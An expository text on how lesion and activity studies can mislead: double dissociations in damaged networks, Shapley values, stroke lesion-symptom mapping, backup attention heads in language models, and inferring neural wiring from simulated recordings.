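The damage differs in place, type or timing in all these crossovers except Plaut's 1995 finding and the flat network's. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, held all three constant. Their network had 200 hidden units and learned to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They damaged one trained network in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3% of its connections.

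The severity of impairment followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, with most lesions causing moderate impairment and a few causing very mild or severe impairment. Scores on different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some lesions impaired regular verbs while largely sparing irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. Pairs of lesions with opposite effects were easy to find in nearly every comparison, but few lesions left irregular verbs much less impaired than regular ones.

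Juola and Plunkett compare this to a neurologist in an emergency ward, who sees many patients with unremarkable problems and writes up the few surprising ones. If the impairments followed an exact bell curve, about 24 of the 1,065 lesions at each end would lie more than two standard deviations from the average. A researcher could report a double dissociation by publishing one case from each end and leaving out the ordinary cases between them.

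Part of the variation probably comes from small tests. The network was trained on only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged version got 20 of them right, so losing one of those words lowered its score by 5 percentage points. If each of the 20 words independently had an 80% chance of surviving a lesion, the score would typically vary by about 9 points by chance. For the more than 2,200 regular nouns, it would vary by less than 1 point. The words share connections, so they don't survive independently, but a short word list still makes extreme scores more likely.

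Testing a patient more thoroughly can't rule out this kind of chance. A significant difference between CAV's scores on abstract and concrete words shows that CAV probably had a lasting advantage with abstract words, but not whether the advantage came from the region that was damaged or from the particular connections that happened to be lost there. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing many patients. If damage to a clean-up path usually causes the advantage, patients who have it should tend to have damage in similar places. If the advantage is mostly luck, their lesions should be spread across the same places as everyone else's. Plaut and Shallice couldn't make this comparison because only one such patient was known.

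### How researchers simulate the damage

These results also depend on how researchers damage the network. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, identify five common methods: cutting connections, removing units, adding random noise to the weights, adding noise to the units' activity, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Plaut and Shallice found that three of these methods had equivalent effects on their network, and many later researchers used a single method without checking the others.

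Guest and colleagues tested this assumption on a model of knowledge about animals and artefacts (human-made objects). Lambon Ralph and colleagues had built the model and damaged it in two ways to imitate two brain diseases. Cutting connections impaired naming in general, as in semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about the world. Adding noise to the weights made animals harder to name than artefacts, as often happens after a brain infection with the herpes simplex virus.

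Guest and colleagues reproduced this difference with the same training items. But when they trained the network on an earlier set of items from the same line of research, cutting connections made artefacts harder to name than animals. They traced the results to statistics of the training items, including the average number of features for animals and for artefacts. In a second model, which carries out routine sequences of actions, every method of damage except shrinking the weights had much the same effect.

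A dissociation in a damaged network may reflect the training data and the method of damage as much as the network's organisation. Bullinaria suggests shrinking the weights as a smooth substitute for removing parts when a large enough network isn't practical. This method needs particular caution because a given amount of shrinkage affects a given network in exactly the same way every time, so a study that relies on it can't detect the chance differences that Juola and Plunkett found. If performance never improves as the weights shrink, the study also can't produce a crossover within one network, because the amount of shrinkage acts as a single resource.

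### What counts as a module

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "module" means. Bullinaria sees no conflict between Plaut's result and the claim that fully distributed networks don't produce double dissociations when other factors are equal. The direct and clean-up paths are separate parts of the network with different roles, so the only question is whether to call them modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word and describing the models instead.

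That would settle the dispute over Plaut and Shallice's two paths, but not the one over double dissociations that arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett lesioned random samples of the same network's connections, so calling the damaged parts modules would make almost any collection of connections a module.

A double dissociation may also reveal a real difference between two tasks that involves only a tiny part of the system a person uses for either. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems, when nearly all of the machinery is the same.

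Chater also describes a case where the normal system has no such difference. People usually stand and use their preferred hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the other one but can't write well with it, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes from the alternatives available after each injury, even though both tasks normally use the same limbs.

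### Proof or evidence

The networks show that a double dissociation doesn't prove that modules exist. But it is less clear that neuropsychologists thought it did. Davies argues that they have always reasoned as other scientists do, by looking for the best explanation of their evidence, and that no evidence logically guarantees a theory. The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz called the argument from double dissociation logically insufficient in 1968, and John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that it isn't valid in general.

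Some researchers did make stronger claims. Besides Teuber's "conclusive proof", Bullinaria and Chater quote a 1976 paper in which Oscar Marin and colleagues said that double dissociations should at least yield a list of the mind's functional subsystems. Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat the inference as almost a matter of logic. Davies is probably right about the method at its best, but the networks showed that these people were mistaken.

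How strongly a double dissociation supports separate modules depends on how often systems without modules produce one. Suppose a psychologist considers separate modules and a single system equally likely. If 60% of studies would find a double dissociation in a modular system and 5% in a single system, finding one makes modules 12 times as likely as a single system. But if researchers search through many patients for the most striking pair, these figures might rise to 95% and 50%, and modules would be only about twice as likely. These percentages are invented, but damaging networks without modules can help researchers estimate the rate for single systems, as long as the networks resemble the brain in the ways that matter.

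Evidence from patients can still be strong evidence against a specific theory. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient KF could barely repeat two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice at first called this "theoretically impossible", and the case shifted support towards theories with another route into long-term memory. Chater also accepts that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence when a whole class of models can't reproduce it.

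In tests of reading aloud, a patient called KT read every regular word and invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest invented ones. Some psychologists have taken this double dissociation as evidence for one module that applies pronunciation rules and another that stores whole words. Bullinaria reports that damage to networks with a single route from spelling to sound can produce KT's pattern but not WB's. KT's problem therefore doesn't require a separate module for irregular words, but WB's suggests that these networks are missing something.

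## Measuring what each part contributes by removing parts

Most lesion studies, whether of transistors or of patients who show a double dissociation, compare an intact system with one that has a single injury. This can mislead when parts back each other up. Suppose either of two units can perform a task. Removing one has no effect because the other still works, but removing both makes the system fail. A researcher who removed only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

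Something similar happens in mouse brains. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on a motor region that keeps a planned movement in memory. When experimenters briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move.

### Shapley values

Game theorists have a way to divide credit among parts that work together. Imagine taking every part out of a system, then putting them back one at a time in a random order. A part's contribution in that order is the change in performance when it goes back. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over every possible order:

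γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of parts that go back before part i, and v(S) is the system's performance when only the parts in S are working.

Performance is 1 if the system does the task and 0 if it doesn't. With both A and B removed, restoring A first raises performance from 0 to 1, and restoring B then adds nothing. If B is restored first, the reverse is true. The Shapley value averages each unit's contribution over the two orders, so it is one half for each, although removing either one alone has no effect.

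An exact calculation requires measuring the system's performance for every combination of working and missing parts. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 524,288 for 19 parts and more than two quadrillion for 51. Researchers can instead estimate the values by sampling random orders of the parts. Sampling 1,000 orders of 51 parts takes about 51,000 tests, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

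A Shapley value still doesn't show how a part contributes. If the task needs both A and B, whichever is restored last gets all the credit. Each is last in half of the possible orders, so each again has a value of one half.

| | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| The task needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

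If removing several parts together reduces performance by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each one alone, this suggests that the parts can replace each other. A combined reduction smaller than that sum suggests that they depend on each other. In either case, a contribution score measures how much a part affects performance but doesn't identify the operation it performs.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

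*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single lesions with Shapley values on a network that plays Space Invaders. The network has 19 units and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm produced both its layout and its weights. Twelve of the units receive a compressed description of two successive screens, and six represent the available actions. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

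Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed each unit and each connection by itself, and had the network play 8,192 games after each lesion. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the units and 1,000 of the connections. These estimates used about 70,000 combinations of lesions, with 16 games for each.

The two methods disagreed most about unit 0. Removing it, along with all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect, but it had the highest Shapley value of any unit. Removing only one of those connections, a loop from unit 0 back to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion. Another connection, from input unit −4, seemed unimportant when removed alone but had a large negative Shapley value, which means that the network did better without that connection on average across many combinations of lesions.

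Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the activity of these units to find out why. Unit 0 stands for taking no action. Input −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it.

| Loop on unit 0 | Connection from unit −4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal play |
| Intact | Removed | Normal play |
| Removed | Intact | The player mostly does nothing and scores poorly |
| Removed | Removed | Normal play |

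If normal play counts as 1 and doing nothing as 0, these four results alone give the loop a Shapley value of ½ and the connection from unit −4 a value of −½. Lesioning one connection at a time reveals the loop's importance but not the harm the other connection can do.

Neuroscientists call the recovery in the last row a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury restores an ability that the first disrupted. They first described it in cats in the 1960s. One theory is that the second injury removes a competitor that the first had freed from inhibition. The network's weights stayed fixed, so inhibition between competing units can produce the effect without relearning.

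Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion results biased, but they had no independent measure of each part's importance. The result for unit 0 is also correct, since the network plays about as well without it. Single lesions show what happens if one part fails. Shapley values average the effect of removing a part over networks that are missing, on average, half their other parts, and many of these networks barely resemble the original. The traced mechanism is stronger evidence of bias, though it explains the two connections' scores better than unit 0's top rank, because removing the unit removes both connections together.

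In the same study, the single lesions that most lowered the score also tended to cause the largest changes in functional connectivity. Shapley values had no such relationship with functional connectivity. The agreement between the first two measures is weak evidence that they found the key parts, because both came from the same single lesions and neither could reveal an effect that appears only when two parts are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions to test specific hypotheses instead of mapping function.

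### Simulated deficits in real stroke patients

Neurologists can't choose which parts of a patient's brain to remove, so they compare many patients whose strokes damaged different places. In lesion-symptom mapping, software divides brain scans into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, it tests whether patients with damage there are more likely to have a symptom. The standard version tests every voxel separately, even though damage in different voxels is often related, because a blocked artery damages much of the tissue it supplies.

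Suppose a function depends on area A, and damage to either half of A causes a deficit. Area B plays no part in the function, but the same artery supplies both areas. Of 100 patients, 20 have damage to the left half of A and to B, 20 have damage to the right half of A and to B, and 60 have damage elsewhere.

| Location | Patients with a deficit, if the location is damaged | Patients with a deficit, if it is spared |
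|---|---|---|
| Left half of A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| Right half of A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| B | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |

B predicts the deficit perfectly and each half of A predicts it less well, so the map will wrongly point to B. Adding another 900 patients with the same pattern of strokes would only make this error more statistically significant.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error. Nobody knows the true location of a real function well enough for this, so they invented deficits and assigned them to real scans from 581 stroke patients. For each of 90,469 voxels, they counted every patient with damage there as having the deficit, ran the standard analysis, and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the region the analysis picked out.

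The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the blood vessels, often shifting a site from the brain's surface into the white matter beneath it or towards the middle cerebral artery. Mah and colleagues then made the deficits more realistic by tying each one to a Brodmann area, a region on a standard map of the cortex. Losing at least a fifth of the area caused a deficit 90% of the time, and the average error was 15.9 millimetres. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, a study of people with language problems after a stroke, found similar errors, though the errors were smaller when the simulated functions followed the territories of the arteries.

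This kind of error could explain a dispute about spatial neglect, a condition in which patients fail to notice things on one side. Some evidence pointed to Brodmann areas 39 and 44, in the parietal and frontal lobes, but one lesion study pointed to the superior temporal gyrus, in the temporal lobe. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to either area 39 or area 44, and the standard analysis located it in the superior temporal gyrus. The simulation can't establish which damage causes neglect, but it shows that the lesion study's result doesn't rule out the other two areas.

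### The dispute over the remedy

Mah and colleagues proposed multivariate methods, which analyze damage across the whole brain at once. One such method, a machine-learning classifier, correctly identified areas 39 and 44 in their simulation. They cautioned that the classifier would need hundreds or thousands of patients and might fail when a function depended on more areas.

Other researchers preferred smaller changes. Nachev (2014) replied to two of them in a letter, *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, arguing that even a function with a single location needs multivariate methods, because the problem comes from the shape of the lesions. Combining voxels into large regions would hide the errors inside those regions. Adjusting for the total size of each lesion would bias the results against the cortex, because lesions that reach it tend to be larger.

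Later simulations gave conflicting results on whether multivariate methods were better. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, reported a clear advantage for them using the same 581 patients. They compared machine learning and Shapley values with two methods that examine one area at a time. In the graded simulations below, simulated performance fell in proportion to the damage. The percentages give the share of 41 areas that each method correctly classified as involved or not involved.

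| Simulated deficit | One area at a time (two methods) | Machine learning | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 33%, 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Two redundant areas, all-or-nothing | 39%, 47% | 98% | 93% |
| Two redundant areas, graded | 19%, 33% | 52% | 64% |
| Areas 39 and 44, redundant and graded | 22%, 29% | 26% | 33% |

In the last row, the multivariate methods were hardly more accurate than the others, although they gave the wrong areas much less weight. Zavaglia and colleagues also trained the multivariate methods in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results. If "most accurate" means closest to the simulated truth, as it does elsewhere in the paper, researchers studying real deficits couldn't choose their results this way.

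In *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, Sperber and Umarova (2024) doubted that success in such simple simulations would carry over to patients. They repeatedly drew 120 patients at random from a group of 180 and applied a multivariate method that keeps as few regions as possible. The method picked the right region almost every time for simulated deficits with one cause, but the regions it chose for the same patients' real problems with attention and copying drawings varied drastically between samples.

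The samples may have been too small, or the real deficits may have had many causes. But Sperber and Umarova also point out that if two regions are nearly always damaged together, damage to either one predicts the deficit, and no statistical method can determine from the data which one caused it. *Critical-Network Lesion-Symptom Mapping* (Walker, Kurteff and colleagues, 2026) responds to this ambiguity by reporting a set of plausible combinations of regions instead of a single best map.

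The largest of these tests is *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026), with 959 patients and 384,780 simulated analyses. When methods that test each voxel separately found a significant result, they missed the true site entirely a third of the time. On average, 96.2% of the voxels they flagged were outside it. The multivariate method's maps matched the true site better overall, but the simpler methods hit it more often and covered more of it.

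Moore and colleagues got better results by dividing each patient's damage scores by the square root of the lesion's volume, though about 94% of flagged voxels were still wrong. In *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026) instead treated volume as a separate variable in the statistical model. This cut the median number of flagged voxels from 584 to 11 without increasing the share that were correct. The two findings don't conflict, but "controlling for lesion size" can describe either a modest improvement or the loss of most of the signal.

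### Networks that compensate for missing parts

When researchers remove part of a language model, the remaining parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after one attention layer, a part that moves information between words, was removed, another layer could compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and might train a network to work without some of its parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect in the model Pythia-1B across a million pieces of text. It found self-repair for many individual attention heads, the components of an attention layer, but the repair was incomplete.

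*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John" on its internal scale. Three attention heads help produce the correct name, but removing them changes the margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing all 11 does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the heads can replace each other.

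Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part, however researchers measure single parts of the intact model. Their method removes the three known heads, then tests whether removing each remaining head has a larger effect than it did before. It ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method needs far fewer tests than trying every combination, but the researcher has to know which heads to remove first.

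Partial damage doesn't always mean that a model has backups. In each of several models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads that seemed most responsible for continuing a repeated sequence. This eliminated 3.6% to 63.7% of the models' benefit from repetition. In four models, removing these five heads and separately removing the rest of a larger group caused losses that added up to much more than the loss from removing the whole group. This is the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2 small and suggests that the heads depend on one another.

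*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) questions whether backups switch on at all. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score for the right answer, and a later part always adds 2 minus 40% of whatever the earlier part adds. In the intact model, the later part adds 2 − 2 = 0, so removing it changes nothing. If the earlier part is removed instead, the later part adds 2, and the score falls by 3 rather than 5. The later part appears to be a backup that switched on, although it followed the same rule throughout.

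To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. A part that switches on should stay level until enough of the signal has gone and then change, while one that follows a fixed rule should change steadily. Straight lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Ahmad and colleagues had selected parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the models.

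The researchers also tested ten heads involved in the sentence about Mary and John. Seven followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Removing a signal completely can't show whether a part has switched on or was opposing the signal all along, because the output can be the same in both cases. Researchers have to weaken the signal gradually to tell the difference.

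## Inferring wiring from activity in simulated circuits

Tracing the connections between neurons directly is slow and expensive, and often impossible. Recording their activity is much easier, so neuroscientists have long tried to work out the wiring from recordings alone. Jonas and Kording tried this on the chip with a Granger analysis, which found some real links, missed one and reported one that did not exist. Simulated circuits allow a more systematic test, because their builders chose every connection and can check an estimate link by link.

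### From correlation to connection

The simplest method links any two neurons whose activity is correlated. A stricter method, partial correlation, measures how strongly two neurons are still correlated after controlling for the activity of all the other recorded neurons.

A linear circuit shows what each method can recover. Suppose each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the other units' activities, plus some noise of its own. For the whole circuit,

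x = Wx + e

Here x is the list of activities and W is the table of weights, in which Wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i. The list e holds each unit's noise, which is independent of the others and has a variance of 1. Solving for x gives

x = (I − W)⁻¹e

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The covariance matrix C, which records how much each pair of units varies together, is then

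C = (I − W)⁻¹[(I − W)⁻¹]ᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If signals die away as they go round the circuit, (I − W)⁻¹ equals I + W + W² + W³ and so on. W contains the direct connections, W² the routes with two steps, and W³ those with three. All these routes contribute to the covariance, so two units can be strongly correlated without any direct connection.

Inverting C removes most of this mixing:

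P = C⁻¹ = (I − W)ᵀ(I − W)

For two different units i and j, this works out as

Pᵢⱼ = −Wᵢⱼ − Wⱼᵢ + Σₗ WₗᵢWₗⱼ

and their partial correlation is −Pᵢⱼ / √(PᵢᵢPⱼⱼ). The diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ is 1 plus the squares of all the weights that unit i sends out. The first two terms of Pᵢⱼ are the direct connections, and the sum covers every unit that both i and j drive. The longer routes have disappeared.

Correlation and partial correlation can each suggest a connection between two units that aren't connected, as in the following circuits of three units. In the first, A drives both B and C with a weight of 1. B and C each have a variance of 2, half from A and half from their own noise, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. In the second, A and B both drive C with a weight of 0.5. A and B vary independently, but their shared entry in the inverse covariance matrix P is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and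 their diagonal entries are both 1.25, so their partial correlation is −0.25 / 1.25 = −0.2.

| Circuit | Unconnected pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B and C | B and C | 0.5 | 0 (but 0.5 if nobody recorded A) |
| A and B drive C | A and B | 0 | −0.2 |

Partial correlation removes the false link in the first circuit only if the researcher recorded the shared input. In the second circuit, it creates a false link between A and B. If C is very active while A is quiet, B was probably active, so A and B seem negatively correlated once the researcher controls for C. The researcher might then conclude that they inhibit each other.

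*A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling* (Marrelec and Benali, 2009) derives the general version of this result for brain regions. A partial correlation of zero means that two regions have no direct link, unless several effects happen to cancel exactly. A nonzero partial correlation means that they are connected, drive a common target, or both. Partial correlation also can't show the direction of a link, because Pᵢⱼ and Pⱼᵢ are always equal. How much the false links between regions that only share a target matter depends on the circuit. In each of two published models of the same five brain regions, only one unconnected pair shared a target.

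### Models that predict spikes

Many researchers instead fit a model that predicts each neuron's spikes. The most common is the generalised linear model, or GLM. In a simple version, the firing rate λᵢ of neuron i at time t is

log λᵢ(t) = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ(t)

where bᵢ sets the neuron's usual rate and hⱼ(t) summarises the recent spikes of neuron j, with the latest usually counting most. If a recent spike from neuron j adds 0.7 to the sum, neuron i fires about twice as fast. The analyst adjusts all the weights together until the recorded spikes are as probable as possible. As in partial correlation, neuron j should get a large weight only if its spikes help to predict neuron i after the other neurons have had their say, but because the model uses past spikes to predict later ones, it also gives each link a direction.

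Inferring wiring from activity can work well on simulated data. Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger (2015), in *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons*, fitted a generalized linear model to simulated networks much larger than earlier versions of the method could handle. They recovered a synfire chain (a series of neuron groups, each triggering the next) embedded in random connections.

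Unrecorded neurons are a harder problem, as in the first three-unit circuit. *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) calls this the main obstacle to inferring wiring, since experimenters can record only a small part of a large network at once. It proposes recording many different subsets of the neurons briefly, one after another, and combining the results. If researchers recorded a random 200 out of 1,000 neurons each time, any given pair would appear together in about 4% of recordings. After 100 recordings, about 98% of pairs would have appeared together at least once.

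### False links in a ring of neurons

Recording every neuron would solve that problem, but the inferred connections could still be wrong. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) describes a simulated network in which a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest. The neurons often fired in synchrony, so the recordings contained too few different patterns of activity, and the estimates were wrong even for weak connections. More varied data might have helped.

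Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found errors that remain even with unlimited data from every neuron. They simulated a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, and multiplied every weight by a single number r. Changing r changed how strongly the neurons affected one another but not which neurons were connected. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the network followed its input like a sensory circuit when the connections were weak, amplified the input when they were medium, and could hold a pattern of activity as a memory when they were strong.

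Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, gives the equations for the strongest setting. The ring has 100 neurons, and the weight between two neurons at a distance d is

W = exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − a·exp(−d²/2σ₂²)

with σ₁ = 6.98, σ₂ = 7.00 and a = 1.0005. The second term is always slightly larger than the first, so every connection is inhibitory. Inhibition is strongest between neurons about nine places apart and has almost vanished by 25. The input to neuron i is

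gᵢ = r Σⱼ Wᵢⱼsⱼ + b(1 + ξᵢ)

where r is 0.025, b is a steady drive that all the neurons receive, ξᵢ is noise and sⱼ is the recent output of neuron j, which jumps when that neuron spikes and then decays over about 10 milliseconds. A neuron spikes whenever its input exceeds a threshold.

The steady drive is enough to make every neuron fire, but active neurons silence those a short distance away. With strong connections, the activity settles into several bumps around the ring. With these weights, the bumps should form about 25 places apart, and inhibition at that distance is less than 3% of its maximum. Neurons in the middle of neighbouring bumps therefore fire together, although they have almost no connection. If noise pushes one bump along the ring, the others tend to move with it.

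A method should be able to explain away this correlation, because the recording includes all the neurons that pass the influence between the bumps. Das and Fiete found that even sophisticated methods didn't fully do so and inferred direct links instead. The failure comes from model mismatch. A GLM, for example, assumes that a neuron's firing rate grows exponentially with its input, while the simulated neurons follow a different rule. The fitted model therefore gets the effect of each real connection slightly wrong, leaving some correlation that a false link between the bumps can account for.

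A simpler mismatch shows why more data doesn't help and why strong connections make the problem worse. Suppose again that A drives B and C, but the recording of A contains as much noise as signal, and the analyst treats it as accurate. The table shows what the analyst would find for B and C with infinitely long recordings.

| Weight from A to B and C | Correlation of B and C | Partial correlation, accurate recording of A | Partial correlation, noisy recording of A |
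|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 |

An inaccurate model does little harm when connections are weak, because there is little correlation to explain away. When connections are strong, the correlation is large and such a model leaves nearly all of it in place. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) sums this up as "correlations hurt causation".

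Since every model of a brain is somewhat wrong, Das and Fiete propose collecting different data. The experimenter would briefly suppress the network with a simple signal, pushing its activity far from its usual patterns, and analyse what happens just afterwards. At first, activity reflects mostly the direct connections, because the bumps haven't had time to form again. Das and Fiete expect that, with enough such data, even plain correlation could estimate the connections much better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. An earlier version of the paper, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* (2019), also suggests injecting strong noise.

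The remedy is attractive because researchers don't have to stimulate and track neurons one by one, but it may take many repetitions. If only the first 20 milliseconds after each push were useful, collecting eight minutes of data would take 24,000 pushes. Das and Fiete say only that the remedy "might" reduce the bias.

### Later tests on simulated networks

Yoon tried a different remedy, using a more flexible model on the same ring. One part estimates a weight for each pair of neurons from their spikes. The other part, a graph neural network, sends signals between the neurons in proportion to those weights and predicts the next spikes. Training improves the predictions without using the true wiring. Yoon compared the model with a GLM on eight minutes of simulated spikes. In the table, an error of 0 would mean a perfect match with the true weights. Prediction scores are in bits per spike, and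 higher is better.

| Simulated ring | GLM: wiring error | GLM: prediction | Graph network: wiring error | Graph network: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several bumps, no changing input | 0.244 | 0.695 | 0.061 | 0.882 |
| Several bumps, changing input | 0.259 | 0.724 | 0.073 | 0.916 |
| One bump, changing input | 0.125 | 2.534 | 0.048 | 2.652 |

The GLM made the mistakes that Das and Fiete had described, inferring false links between neurons in different bumps. Its error roughly halved in a ring with only one bump, where distant neurons no longer fired together. That ring also had different connections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, but the change is in the expected direction.

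Adding the changing input improved both models' predictions but made their wiring estimates slightly worse. Yoon found a similar pattern after hiding some neurons and adding stand-ins for them to the model. Adding more stand-ins kept improving the predictions, but the wiring error stopped falling and sometimes rose. A researcher working on a real brain can measure only how accurate the predictions are, so they could choose the model with the less accurate wiring.

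The graph network also benefited from a built-in assumption that the weight from one neuron to another equals the weight in the other direction, which is true of the ring but not of many real circuits. Yoon then applied it to 19 mouse neurons that signal head direction, and found that neurons with similar preferred directions excited each other and inhibited the rest, as ring theories of these cells predict. Nobody knows the true wiring of these neurons, and the analysis had already placed them on a ring according to their preferred directions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the simulations.

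Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, use timing to separate direct connections from longer routes. They prove that in a wide range of large networks, the covariance at each frequency has the same form as in the linear circuit: a sum over direct connections, two-step routes and so on. Signals take longer to travel longer routes, so direct connections produce the fastest peaks in the correlation between two neurons. At high enough frequencies, only the direct connections matter, and researchers can estimate them without recording the whole network. Wakhloo and Mizera reconstruct connections among 200 neurons in a simulated network of 1,000, using 5.6 hours of recording.

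Wakhloo and Mizera's result doesn't contradict Das and Fiete's, because the proof requires a network whose neurons fire out of step and whose overall activity is steady, and it excludes the kind of large coordinated pattern that the ring produces. Wakhloo and Mizera note that the same network can be in a suitable state with one input but not with another. So both papers imply that experimenters may learn more about wiring by changing a circuit's state than by recording its usual activity for longer.

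Sometimes the data fit several wirings equally well, in which case the wiring is not identifiable. Suppose two neurons always have exactly the same activity, and a third neuron receives input from them with a total weight of 1. All of the weight could come from either neuron, or half from each, and no recording of their usual activity could distinguish these cases. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, examine this problem in recurrent networks that researchers train to reproduce recorded activity and then study as stand-ins for the brain. They show that the usual ways of training these networks can produce structure in the connections that has nothing to do with the activity, so a neuroscientist who interpreted that structure would be explaining an accident of training.

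### Simulated brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain rather than spikes. Researchers use it to infer links between whole regions, but before 2011 they had rarely checked their methods against known answers. That year, Stephen Smith and colleagues tested many of these methods on 28 sets of simulated scans. They simulated neural activity in a network of regions, then passed it through a model of how blood flow responds. The networks in the first four sets had 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions. The data and results are on FMRIB's *NetSim* page.

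Partial correlation was among the best methods for finding which regions were linked, along with related methods and several kinds of Bayes net, which compare possible networks of cause and effect. Methods based on subtler statistical features of the signals found fewer of the links. Methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, did very poorly. The direction of a link was harder to find with every method, although a measure called Patel's τ was reasonably successful.

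According to *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, Smith and colleagues set the average delay between regions at about 50 milliseconds, near the top of the realistic range, to make lags easier for the lag-based methods to detect. Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, list three obstacles: blood flow responds faster in some regions than in others, scanners take images slowly, and the images are noisy. Suppose X drives Y with a delay of 50 milliseconds, but blood flow takes half a second longer to respond in X than in Y. Y's signal will then appear to lead X's by 450 milliseconds, and a lag-based method will wrongly infer that Y drives X. If the scanner takes an image every two seconds, the interval between images is 40 times as long as the delay.

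Granger causality has done better in other simulations. *Effective connectivity*, a review of these methods, cites several that supported its use on fMRI data and one that found it better than Bayes nets for long recordings but worse for short ones. The review adds that Smith and colleagues didn't test dynamic causal modelling, a popular method that fits an explicit model of neural activity and blood flow. They had used its equations to generate the scans, so its model would have closely matched the simulated data.

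The largest errors came from drawing the regions in the wrong places. If a drawn region contains parts of two real ones, it mixes their signals, and the analysis finds links between mixed signals. Smith and colleagues advise great caution about results that rely on regions from a standard anatomical atlas.

### Influence that runs against the message

Better measurements would help with delays and noise, but the inferred direction of influence can still be misleading. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) cites an earlier result that, in networks with feedback, Granger influence can be stronger in the direction opposite to the message, even with ideal measurements.

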